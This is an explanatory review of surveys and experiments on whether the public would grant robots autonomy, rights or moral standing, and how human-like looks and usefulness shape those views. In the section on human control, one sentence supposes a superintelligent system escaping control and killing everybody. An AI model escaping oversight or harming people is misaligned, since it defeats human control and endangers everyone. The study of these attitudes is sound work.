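# Public willingness to grant robots autonomy and moral standing: the effects of human-likeness and usefulness

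## What does it mean to grant a robot autonomy or moral standing?

A small field of research covers public attitudes to robot autonomy and robot rights. It draws on psychology, law, philosophy and human-robot interaction, the study of how people deal with robots. Researchers ask ordinary people how far a robot should act without supervision, whether it should have rights, and whether people can wrong it. They then study what might influence the answers, including how human-like and how useful the robot is.

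Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, follow the International Federation of Robotics in defining a robot as a physical system with enough programmed autonomy to move around and handle objects. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works mainly digitally. Many robots run on AI, but a chatbot has no body that people could damage, and opinions about robots may not carry over to chatbots.

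Politicians took up the subject before anyone knew much about public opinion on it. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Later that year Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for Sophia, a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body) made by Hanson Robotics. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls such gestures publicity stunts. That seems a fair description of Sophia's citizenship but a little harsh for the Parliament's request. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, surveyed 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia in 2020 and 2021, and knew of no earlier study of lay opinion on robots' rights.

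### One robot, three questions

A home-care robot might vacuum an elderly woman's flat, fetch things for her and remind her to take her pills. Should it choose its own cleaning route? Should it have the right to refuse an order? If her grandson smashed it with a hammer, would he have wronged the robot itself?

Operational autonomy means carrying out tasks and choosing actions, such as which route to take, without human supervision. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) defines it as the degree to which a human operator is uninvolved while the robot runs. A robot vacuum that cleans a room alone has a high degree of operational autonomy, while a robot steered by a hidden operator has almost none. The paper reviews 500 papers on human-robot interaction. Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition of autonomy, 178 used this one, so an engineer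 who calls a robot autonomous most likely means it in this sense.

A robot that refuses an order raises the question of self-determination, a recognised right to make decisions for itself. Many machines can decline a command without having this right. The care robot might withhold a second dose of pills because its manufacturer programmed it to, and the manufacturer could remove that feature without violating any right. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency, the capability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals. Neither capability amounts to a right. A robot has self-determination when people accept that a decision belongs to it and that they ought not to override it.

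The hammer raises the question of moral standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral standing, or moral status, if it matters morally for its own sake. There are also good reasons to leave the care robot intact for other people's sake. It cost money, it belongs to somebody, and the woman may be fond of it. Kant thought that cruelty to animals could make people crueller to other humans, and one might worry about the grandson on the same grounds. To exclude these reasons, suppose that nobody owns the robot, nobody likes it and nobody is watching. A person who still objects to the hammer on the robot's behalf thinks the robot has moral standing.

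A person can consistently grant a robot one of these things and withhold the others. Most owners of robot vacuums presumably let the machine roam but would find talk of its rights silly. Someone else might believe that the care robot suffers when hit with the hammer, yet want a nurse to supervise everything it does and give it no say in anything. Adults treat seven-year-olds in a somewhat similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a child has full moral status, but adults may still overrule her for her own good.

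It is also coherent, though it looks odder, to grant a robot a right to decide without any moral standing. A person might want the law to recognise the care robot's refusals as binding on the family and the manufacturer, purely to protect the woman from an overdose, while thinking that nobody can wrong a robot, just as nobody can wrong a door lock. Self-determination also does not require operational autonomy. A trainee surgeon may turn down a post, but if she accepts it she operates under supervision, and a robot could have the same arrangement.

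Mixing these up can make research findings seem contradictory. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. They attribute the difference to one team measuring how little humans intervened and the other measuring something closer to the robot's powers of thought.

### Patients, agents and the purpose of a right

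In philosophy, a moral patient is something that can be wronged, and a moral agent is something that can do wrong and be responsible for it. Most adults are both, but a baby is only a moral patient. If the grandson smashes the care robot, he wrongs the robot only if it is a moral patient. If the robot drops the woman on the way to bed, the question is whether it is a moral agent or whether the blame lies with the people who built it and sent it there.

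An act can also be wrong without wronging *someone*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of a rich person who gives nothing to charity. This may be wrong, but the rich person didn't owe the money to anyone in particular. Someone who breaks a promise, however, wrongs the person they made it to and normally owes them an apology. The claim that smashing a robot is wrong is therefore weaker than the claim that smashing it wrongs the robot.

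According to the interest theory of rights, a right exists to further its holder's interests. Babies and animals can hold such rights, including a right not to be tortured. A robot's right not to be smashed would similarly protect it as a moral patient. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over what others must do; a computer's owner, for example, can allow or forbid others to touch it. Babies cannot exercise that control, so under this theory they have no rights. A robot's right to refuse orders fits the will theory better, because it would let the robot run its own affairs as an agent. Philosophers have argued for centuries over which theory is correct, but interpreting surveys only requires noticing that "rights" can mean protection or control.

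Granting a robot rights need not mean granting it autonomy or moral standing, because some rights exist for the convenience of humans. Companies own property, sign contracts and go to court. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts that the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that freedom of speech applies to corporations, and in 2014 extended the free exercise of religion to privately held ones. None of these rights requires anyone to believe that a company has feelings. Chesterman calls this the instrumental case for legal personality, which concerns who can act, and contrasts it with the inherent case, which concerns who ought to count.

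*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats all personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can separate and recombine to suit its needs. In one of its examples, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. Another is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017 under a law that does not describe it as conscious. It is much more contested whether a robot's moral standing also depends on what suits the community.

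Virginia's legislature gave delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), doubts that the robots therefore hold rights, because the same statute mentions rights for bicycles, and a driver who crushed a delivery robot would presumably compensate its owner.

The same ambiguity affects survey answers. De Graaf and colleagues asked about 20 rights, including a right to "make decisions for itself" (their plainer wording for self-determination) and a right not to be abused. Answers on the right against abuse, which seems to be the item about moral standing, correlated with answers on access to energy and software updates, and much less with answers on voting or owning property. One explanation the researchers offer is that participants were thinking of damage to other people's property. If so, a "yes" to the abuse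 item is weak evidence that people think it is possible to wrong a robot.

### Human-likeness and usefulness

Human-likeness is resemblance to a human in looks, behaviour or apparent mental life, and a robot can have one of these without the others. The care robot could have a face and two arms but never speak, or it could be a white cylinder that apologises when it bumps into the woman's chair. ELIZA, a text program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966, had no body and mostly turned people's statements into questions, but Gray and colleagues report that it convinced many users they were talking to a human.

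Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to something that is not human, as ELIZA's users did. Mind perception is the narrower judgement, correct or not, of what mental capacities a thing has. People may infer a mind from a robot's face, its conversation, or what others have told them about it.

Researchers have to work to separate the effects of a robot's body, behaviour and apparent mind. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, varied body and behaviour as separate features. They also wrote that a machine "expresses emotions", never that it feels them, because some participants think a machine cannot feel. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment that used videos to alter participants' belief that robots could have a conscious mind. Pictures of robots separate these effects less well. In *The Influence of Human-like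 Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the more human the robot looked, the less often participants' explanations mentioned instructions from its user. One possible reason is that people see a human-looking robot as a social being and are reluctant to order it about like a tool. If so, changing a robot's looks also changes the job people imagine for it.

Psychologists often divide perceived mind into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People who watch the care robot work out a route may see agency in it, and they see experience in it if they think the hammer hurts it. Agency in this sense does not by itself make the robot a moral agent. Some later studies found three to five dimensions of perceived mind instead of two.

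Usefulness is the benefit that people expect from a robot. It can be economic (work, profit) or social (care, company). The care robot offers both, since it saves somebody a cleaner's wages and gives the woman something to talk to at night. Experimenters usually vary a robot's *purpose*, which is similar but not identical, since a companion robot that bores its owner has a social purpose but provides little social benefit. Ladak and colleagues, for example, described machines meant for social companionship, entertainment, work for a business, or use as subjects of scientific experiments.

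### How researchers measure attitudes, and how to read the numbers

Researchers most often measure willingness to grant robots autonomy or moral standing with a rating scale. Participants read a statement such as "Robots should have the right to make decisions for themselves" and pick a number from 1 to 7, where 7 means strong agreement or support. Researchers usually average the ratings for several related statements into one score.

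In *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 76 people played a game with a remote robot that collected resources for them. Depending on the round, the robot asked what to collect next, proposed something and waited for a yes or no, or announced its decision. On a 15-item scale with statements like "The robot makes its own choices", the average scores were 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9, respectively. These scores measure how autonomous the robot seemed to participants, who could have answered 7 to every item and still disliked the experience.

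Researchers also use written scenarios, in which people read about a robot and say how they would judge or treat it. This method costs little and works for robots that nobody has built yet, but participants are responding to a description rather than a robot in front of them.

Researchers need a randomised experiment to find out what causes an attitude. People who see feelings in robots may also want to protect them, but perhaps both attitudes come from a general fondness for robots. If researchers randomly assign people to read about either an emotional robot or an emotionless one, the two groups should be similarly fond of robots, and a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the description.

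A conjoint experiment randomly varies many features at once. Ladak and colleagues showed 1,163 people in the United States pairs of "artificial beings", which they defined broadly to include robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, present or future. Participants chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The study covered 11 features, of which each participant saw seven. This method is good for comparing features but poor for measuring how much people care overall, because someone who sees nothing wrong with harming either being still has to pick one. The researchers asked separately whether harming such a being could ever be wrong. Asking what is "morally wrong to harm" also addresses the weaker of the two claims about the hammer.

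On a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4, De Graaf and colleagues found mild support for rights tied mostly to a robot's technical needs, such as energy and updates (mean 5.02), and mild opposition to what they call sociopolitical rights, such as voting and owning property (mean 3.47). These means measure the average level of support, not the share of people who said yes. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 1.46 for the sociopolitical rights. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of people fell between 2.0 and 4.9. An average can also be far from most people's views. When the researchers sorted participants into three groups by their opinions, the groups' means on sociopolitical rights were 5.31, 3.34 and 1.84.

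De Graaf and colleagues asked participants to choose the picture that best matched their idea of a robot. The choice had a correlation (*r*) of 0.181 with how well participants thought robots could interact with the world. A correlation measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The researchers call this correlation weak, and its square means that one measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

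Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect size, *d*. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) reports that people who saw a robot state its limitations rated their liking of it at 3.77 on average, against 3.24 in the comparison group. With a standard deviation of about 0.7, *d* is 0.77, which the paper calls large. When the robot stated its intentions, the means were 3.60 and 3.40, and *d* was 0.28, a small effect.

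If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.77 means that about 78% of the people who heard the robot's limitations liked it more than the average person in the comparison group did. For a *d* of 0.28, the share is about 61%, and with no effect it would be 50%. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that big. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an effect is large enough to matter.

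## How much independence do people say robots should have?

In US surveys from 2021 to 2026, between 11% and 38% of respondents supported legal rights or personhood for AI, depending partly on the wording of the question. Support for keeping AI under human control is around 80%. Neither figure directly measures support for robots making their own decisions. De Graaf and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they included making decisions in their list of 20 rights for robots.

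### Twenty rights for a robot

De Graaf and colleagues took most of the 20 rights from United Nations human rights documents and rewrote them for machines. Food became energy, health became updates and maintenance, and education became the chance to develop new capabilities. They took protection against killing from a draft declaration on animal rights and made it a right not to be "terminated indefinitely", because someone can switch a robot off and later back on.

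The researchers recruited 200 Americans online in April 2020, then people in Europe and Asia in May 2021. They dropped 91 of the later recruits for weak English and another 39 from the Asian sample who had grown up in Europe or the US. That left 97 Europeans and 142 people from Asia. Nearly two-thirds of all participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost a quarter worked in computing or engineering. The samples therefore do not represent the general public of any continent well.

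To see which rights people treated as similar, the researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Six rights formed a group that the researchers named robot rights: energy, updates, developing new capabilities, processing data, a fair trial and freedom from abuse. Thirteen formed the sociopolitical group, which includes voting, standing for office, owning property, fair wages and crossing borders. This group also includes a robot's right to make decisions for itself and its right not to be terminated, although the latter seems similar to the right not to be abused. The pursuit of happiness fitted neither group well, and the researchers left it out.

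Participants mildly opposed sociopolitical rights on average (mean 3.47, against 5.02 for the robot rights), but this doesn't show whether they opposed self-determination. The 3.47 is an average over 13 rights, and De Graaf and colleagues give no separate mean for any of them. If the other 12 rights averaged 3.3, the mean for self-determination would be 5.5, well on the favourable side. If they averaged 3.6, it would be 1.9, which is strong opposition.

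The question about the right to decide also fits its group rather loosely. Its loading, which is roughly its correlation with the group, is 0.60, compared with 0.99 for voting. We can infer that people who would give robots the vote are also more willing than others to let robots decide for themselves, but not how many people would do either.

The favourable score for robot rights also needs careful interpretation. The researchers suspect that some participants saw energy and updates as operating requirements, so a "yes" may mean little more than that a robot needs them to work.

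### What would count as a good reason

De Graaf and colleagues also asked participants how convincing they found 21 reasons for granting robots rights. Participants were asked to suppose that each reason was true, for example that robots can see, hear, smell and taste, before rating it.

Factor analysis again produced two groups. The researchers called ten of the reasons cognition reasons:

- moving around, using language, paying attention, learning and having memories
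- perceiving the world, understanding others and being super-intelligent
- appearing humanlike
- convenience

Nine others became the compassion reasons:

- having feelings, experiencing pain, experiencing pleasure and loving people
- having a conscience, weighing moral considerations and having a unique personality
- acting on its own
- a situation in which humans can no longer be held responsible for what robots do

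The compassion reasons had a mean of 4.62, a little above the midpoint of 4, and the cognition reasons had a mean of 3.73, a little below it. The less convincing cognition group includes a human-like appearance and convenience, the listed reason closest to usefulness. Looking human isn't especially cognitive, but it was grouped there because people who were convinced by language and movement tended to be convinced by appearance too. As with the rights, the group mean doesn't show how convincing people found a human-like appearance by itself. "Convenience" here means that granting the rights would be convenient, as it might be for a company that wanted its robot to sign contracts, so a robot could be extremely useful without its rights being convenient for anybody.

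More surprisingly, acting on its own fell among the compassion reasons. People who thought pain was a good reason for giving robots rights tended to think the same of independent action. The full wording was that robots "can independently make decisions and act on their own", which is close to operational autonomy. Perhaps a machine that acts without instructions seems to have wishes of its own, though the survey data can't show whether this is why. Participants were judging whether independence is a reason to give a robot rights, not whether they would let it work unsupervised.

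Participants also rated what robots will be capable of. They were confident that robots will interact well with the world (mean 5.77), undecided about whether they will think (4.02), and doubtful that they will have feelings (2.67). So the more convincing reasons for rights include several that most participants didn't expect to apply to robots. Some of the opposition to sociopolitical rights may therefore come from people's expectations about what robots will be capable of. For example, someone who would give the vote to a robot with feelings, but expects no robot ever to have them, might answer "no" to robots voting.

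### Enthusiasts, sceptics and the people in between

De Graaf and colleagues sorted participants into three groups, which might be called the enthusiasts, the middle group and the sceptics. The groups differ on nearly everything. The table gives their mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Enthusiasts (99 people) | Middle group (245) | Sceptics (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will be able to think | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
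| Robots will have feelings | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Cognition reasons are convincing | 5.15 | 3.84 | 1.94 |
| Compassion reasons are convincing | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Support for robot rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Support for sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

De Graaf and colleagues write that about 80% of people agree that robots should have energy and updates, process the data they collect, and not be abused. They may have reached this figure by adding together the enthusiasts and the middle group, who make up 79% of participants, instead of counting favourable answers to each question.

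They also conclude that a broad consensus on robot rights will first require agreement about whether robots will ever think and feel. This seems right for the middle group, who found the compassion reasons fairly convincing and mainly doubted that those reasons would apply. It seems optimistic for the sceptics, who found the compassion reasons unconvincing even when told to suppose that robots had the capacity in question. About a fifth of the sample might keep opposing rights for robots even if everyone agreed that robots had feelings.

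The researchers looked for the best predictors of support for sociopolitical rights within each group. In the middle group, the belief that robots will have feelings was the best predictor and accounted for 19% of the variation. Among the enthusiasts, the best predictor was the belief that robots will think. Oddly, enthusiasts who found the cognition reasons more convincing were slightly less willing to grant these rights. These two predictors together accounted for 23% of the variation. The belief that robots will think was also the best predictor among the sceptics. This belief, the cognition reasons, and doubts that robots will have the traits people take to separate humans from animals, such as morality, together accounted for 41%.

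People seemed to require less of a robot before supporting the robot rights. Among the enthusiasts, the belief that robots will interact well with the world was the only predictor of support for these rights, and it was the strongest predictor in the middle group.

These details may not replicate. The researchers used a stepwise method, which tests many predictors and keeps those that improve the prediction, and in groups of fewer than 100 people some will do so by chance. When De Graaf and colleagues analysed the 200 Americans alone in 2021, they found four groups instead of three, with a different set of predictors. In both analyses, willingness was linked to beliefs about robots' capacities, and that general link is more trustworthy than any claim about which beliefs matter to which group.

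Americans were over-represented among the enthusiasts, people from Asia in the middle group, and Europeans and people over 55 among the sceptics. De Graaf and colleagues say that a cultural explanation would be premature, and the averages support their caution. The 200 Americans had a mean of 3.43 for sociopolitical rights, compared with 3.47 overall. The mean for everyone else was therefore about 3.5, so Americans were no more willing on average to grant these rights than the Europeans and Asians taken together.

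### If a machine could feel

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, told 1,061 US adults to assume that sentient AI exists, meaning AI that can feel pleasure and pain. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the legal system should protect the welfare of sentient AI and of eight other groups. They also judged whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether it should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases. The table shows six of the nine groups.

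| | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| People living over 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI ranked last of nine groups on personhood and on lawsuits, even though a group only had to include "at least some" persons and the researchers counted people who only leaned towards yes. Martínez and Winter infer that ordinary people don't think the capacity to feel pleasure and pain is enough for legal rights.

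That is probably correct, but the answers about corporations complicate it. Participants wanted slightly less protection for corporations than for sentient AI, yet a majority thought that corporations include persons and two-thirds would let them sue. Many people seem to have answered the legal questions with existing law in mind, under which companies regularly go to court. If so, the share who accepted personhood for sentient AI, one-third, is a poor estimate of how many people think such a machine could be wronged. The protection score is probably a better measure of that, and it falls at the middle of the scale.

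Participants rated the current legal protection of sentient AI at 24 out of 100, about half the level they wanted. Martínez and Winter suggest that people may therefore see sentient AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups. This suggestion seems weaker than their others, since participants had just been told to assume that sentient AI exists, and it is hard to know what they meant by rating how well the law protects it now.

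The longest-running evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which researchers at the Sentience Institute have repeated since 2021 with samples that match the US population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2021 and 2023 waves. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a newer wave of 1,099 adults, surveyed in November and December 2024.

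In that wave, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Some of these respondents are surely hostile to sentient machines, but a person might also want nobody to build a machine that can suffer and still think that such a machine would deserve protection if somebody built one. Similarly, someone can oppose breeding pugs, which often struggle to breathe, and still want living pugs to get good veterinary care.

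In the 2024 wave, 17% of respondents believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% believed that they don't, and 38% were not sure.

The 2024 wave also suggests that Martínez and Winter's percentages could be somewhat too low. Martínez and Winter recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, using its "representative sample" option. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people recruited in the same way and found less moral concern for AI than in their main sample. Support for the ban was also lower, at 57%. Politics would predict the opposite, because the Prolific group was more liberal and Martínez and Winter had found liberals more willing to protect sentient AI. Differences in age, income, politics, experience with AI and similar factors accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. The rest is unexplained, so it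 is hard to correct for.

### Keeping machines under human control

A recent poll found much firmer views, though it was about AI in general rather than robots. In June 2026, Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 registered US voters for the news service The Center Square. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans. Only 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. Support for eligibility was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans.

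Many of the 77% of voters who want AI to remain a tool must be fairly content with the current rules or have no opinion about them. In The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds*, only 45% of the same voters said that there is too little regulation of AI, while 23% thought the current level about right and 13% thought it too high.

However, the answer "a tool controlled by humans" combined a view about what AI is owed with a view about who should be in charge of it, and people can hold one without the other. There was no good option for someone who thinks an AI could be wronged but wants a human to supervise it at all times. Someone who would let a warehouse robot work alone all night, but dismisses the idea of robot rights, would presumably have picked "tool". The 77% probably includes people with very different views on operational autonomy.

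The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to an AP story on Boston 25 News. Of the two questions on control, this one has the better sample, because NORC drew it from a panel designed to represent the whole adult population. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. But respondents could rate several goals as highly important without having to choose between them, and about as many gave that rating to protecting workers.

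"Human control" is also a broad phrase. Respondents might take it to mean anything from a nurse supervising a care robot to preventing a superintelligent system from escaping and killing everybody. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the AP interviewed, talked about both self-driving trucks travelling the motorway around the clock and the robots in *The Terminator*.

Researchers at Rutgers University asked about something closer to operational autonomy. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten US adults would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority in medical care. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. All five decisions can change the course of someone's life, so people may not feel as strongly about a robot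 choosing its own route around a kitchen.

### How wording changes the figures

People appear considerably more willing to support legal rights for AI when it is described as sentient. Anthis and colleagues compared two separate samples from 2023 that answered nearly the same statement about legal rights. Support was 37.7% when the statement referred to sentient AI and 26.8% when it omitted the word "sentient". The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions within one survey, so other differences between the samples may have contributed to the gap. Still, the 11-point difference is in the expected direction and suggests that some people who would otherwise refuse AI legal rights support them if they assume it has feelings.

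Even the lower of those figures is more than twice the 11% in The Center Square's poll. Differences in how the surveys treat undecided people explain very little of this gap. Pauketat and colleagues leave out anyone with no opinion when they calculate AIMS percentages, which makes support look higher, but leaving out the "not sure" answers from The Center Square's poll only raises its figure from 11% to 12.5%.

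The answer options probably matter more. In the AIMS survey, people rate their agreement with a single statement about rights, and "somewhat agree" counts as support. Voters in the June 2026 poll had to choose between rights and human control. Someone mildly sympathetic to AI rights could agree with the AIMS statement but still choose control in the poll. Martínez and Winter's question was also easy to agree with, because it covered only "at least some" persons and "some possible cases", whereas the "tool" option in the June poll included the word "always". Opinion may also have hardened between 2023 and 2026. The surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from people changing their minds.

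The effect of the word "robot" is harder to tell. When De Graaf and colleagues showed participants a range of pictures, 61% picked one of the two most human-looking as closest to their idea of a robot. People who read "AI" in 2026 may be thinking of a chatbot. Many AIMS questions use the phrase "robots/AIs", so a respondent who pictures a human-looking robot and one who pictures a chatbot can give the same answer even if they disagree about both technologies.

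## Do human-like looks and behaviour make people more willing?

In most experiments, people are more protective of a robot that looks or behaves like a human. There is much less evidence that they would give it more independence, because researchers have mostly asked about harming robots rather than supervising them.

Experiments are useful here because people may not know what sways them. In De Graaf and colleagues' survey, respondents found human-like appearance one of the less convincing reasons for giving robots rights. But someone who rejects appearance as a reason can still wince more when a robot with a face falls over. Researchers can detect that influence by showing different robots to randomly assigned groups, without relying on people to report it.

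### Scoring how human a robot looks

*What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, or ABOT, which scores how human a robot looks. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, 98 people rated photographs of 200 robots for human-likeness, then more than 1,000 others recorded which of 18 physical features each robot had, including eyebrows, fingers and wheels. The researchers used these answers to build an algorithm that predicts a score between 0 and 100, so anyone can score a new robot by answering 18 questions about its features. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises the score to 30.1.

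The experiment in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* used three robots from this database. Toyota's Human Support Robot (HSR), which has one arm with a gripper, scores 9.85. Nao, a doll-sized robot with two arms and two legs, scores 45.92. Nadine, a lifelike android from the University of Geneva, scores 96.95, the highest in the database. Even for the low-scoring HSR, most of the explanations that participants expected from the robot referred to mental capacities, for instance that it wanted to look after its user's health.

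Nao's score below 50 may seem low, since roboticists often call it a humanoid. Rodolphe Gelin of SoftBank Robotics, which made Nao, objected that features such as hair and eyebrows belong to androids, and that gestures and speech do more to make a robot seem human. Tony Belpaeme, a robotics professor, noted that a photograph doesn't show how a robot moves or how big it is. ABOT's makers set out to measure only appearance, so Gelin's objection applies to how other people use the score. Belpaeme's point about size is harder to answer, because size is part of appearance.

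Two robots that both score 50 might also make quite different impressions, because they can be human-like in different ways. Zhejiang University's *ABOT 2.0* (2026), which extends the database to 300 robots, lists four dimensions in the original version: body and limbs, facial features, surface look (such as skin and hair), and wheels or treads. A 2018 talk abstract on Robohub reports a study of 24 robots in which body, face and surface separately predicted what people inferred about a robot.

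### Which features make harm seem worse

Ladak and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment that compared the effect of a human-like body with the effects of ten other features. Participants first read that people tend to think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock. They then saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw the same seven of the 11 features throughout, but the survey drew new levels of those features for every pair. For example, one being might have no body and cooperate with humans "to a great extent", while the other had a human-like body and cooperated "somewhat".

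To see how the researchers got an effect out of these choices, take autonomy, which they described as behaving "without the need for human control" (in other words, operational autonomy). With 1,163 participants, 13 choices each and two beings per choice, there were 30,238 descriptions, and about 19,200 of them mentioned autonomy. We can sort these by level and ask how often participants picked the beings at each level. One being in every pair has to win, so the average must be 50%. The published effects imply the following rates:

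- not at all autonomous: about 44.4%
- somewhat autonomous: about 50.6%
- autonomous to a great extent: about 55.0%

The effect of being somewhat autonomous is therefore 50.6 − 44.4 = 6.2 percentage points. The other features varied at random, so they should balance out between the levels. Ladak and colleagues made essentially the same comparison using a regression. Their 95% confidence interval, which reflects sampling uncertainty, ran from 4.3 to 8.2 points.

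The 6.2% figure could reflect a slight preference among nearly everyone or a strong preference among a few people. It doesn't mean that 6.2% of people care about autonomy, or that harming a somewhat autonomous machine is 6.2% worse.

The table shows the effects for ten of the features. Purpose, the remaining one, had effects of 8 to 12 points.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect (percentage points) |
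|---|---|---|
| Acting on moral judgements | To a great extent vs not at all | 23.7 |
| Expressing emotions | To a great extent vs not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognising emotions | To a great extent vs not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperating with humans | To a great extent vs not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | vs no body | 15.9 |
| Trying to avoid damage | To a great extent vs not at all | 12.2 |
| Using human language | To a great extent vs not at all | 11.3 |
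| Autonomy | To a great extent vs not at all | 10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | To a great extent vs not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | To a great extent vs somewhat | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body | vs no body | 6.6 |

Ladak and colleagues rank features in three groups and place a human-like body in the middle one, behind only moral judgement and emotion expression. This ranking compares a human-like body with no body at all. A robot-like body added 6.6 points over no body, and looking human instead of robotic added another 9.3. The 9.3 is the relevant figure for someone choosing what a *robot* should look like. It is about the same as the effect of autonomy and less than half the effect of either moral judgement or emotion expression.

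The researchers call four of the top five features prosocial: moral judgement, cooperation, and expressing and recognising emotions. They explain this by saying that people see AI as a threat and extend moral concern only to machines that seem to mean well. But the four features don't obviously belong together. A machine that expresses emotions might express rage, and people may care about emotions because they suggest that the machine can suffer. When the researchers asked 20 new people to explain their choices, almost half indicated that they had picked beings that seemed more human because of their features.

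Cooperation is better evidence for the researchers' view. A machine can cooperate without seeming human, yet cooperation had a larger effect than human language, one of the most human traits. Probably both accounts are partly right, and a machine gets the most concern when its behaviour is both human-like and friendly.

None of these numbers measures willingness to grant independence. Ladak and colleagues didn't ask whether an autonomous being should work unsupervised or whether people should respect its decisions. A study they cite, by Lima and colleagues, comes slightly closer. It found that people were more willing to give AIs and robots rights when the researchers described them as "fully autonomous". But it tested how a machine's independence affects people's willingness to grant it rights, not their willingness to allow that independence.

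Participants were also judging machines that existed only as a list of features. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) points out that findings about AI in the abstract may not apply to real systems. Videos of actual robots avoid some of this problem but introduce others.

### Watching people attack robots

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, of people mistreating a robot. In the first, a person tore the legs off Spider, a many-legged robot, one by one. In the other two, people laughed at, kicked and pushed Twofoot, a two-legged robot, or Humanoid, a Unitree G1 with a human form. Participants rated how human the robot seemed, how angry they felt and how willing they would be to interact with it, then answered open questions about morality and the law.

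Spider seemed the least human (2.01 on average), and the gap between Twofoot (2.52) and Humanoid (2.76) could be due to chance. Anger followed a similar pattern. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same participants' averages as 3.04 for Spider, 4.19 for Twofoot and 4.12 for Humanoid. The difference between Spider and either of the others is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. People were also more willing to accept the more human-looking robots as a "buddy", but their willingness to stand next to the robot didn't depend significantly on which one they saw.

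Other signs of concern were less consistent. The 2025 paper states that both Twofoot and Humanoid made people feel significantly guiltier than Spider, but its confidence interval for the difference between Humanoid and Spider includes zero. Software that read participants' faces through their webcams detected more anger at the Twofoot video than at either of the others, and almost none at Humanoid's. Twofoot was the eeriest of the three, so the uncanny valley (the proposed drop in liking for things that look almost human) doesn't seem to have made people less protective.

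The researchers also scored how much more weight each participant gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, and split the sample at the median. They call the upper half high in progressivism, although the questions were about morality, not party politics. High scorers were somewhat more willing to be physically near the robot (5.97 against 5.46). The interaction between moral outlook and robot was not significant, so there was no clear sign that a robot's form affected the two halves differently.

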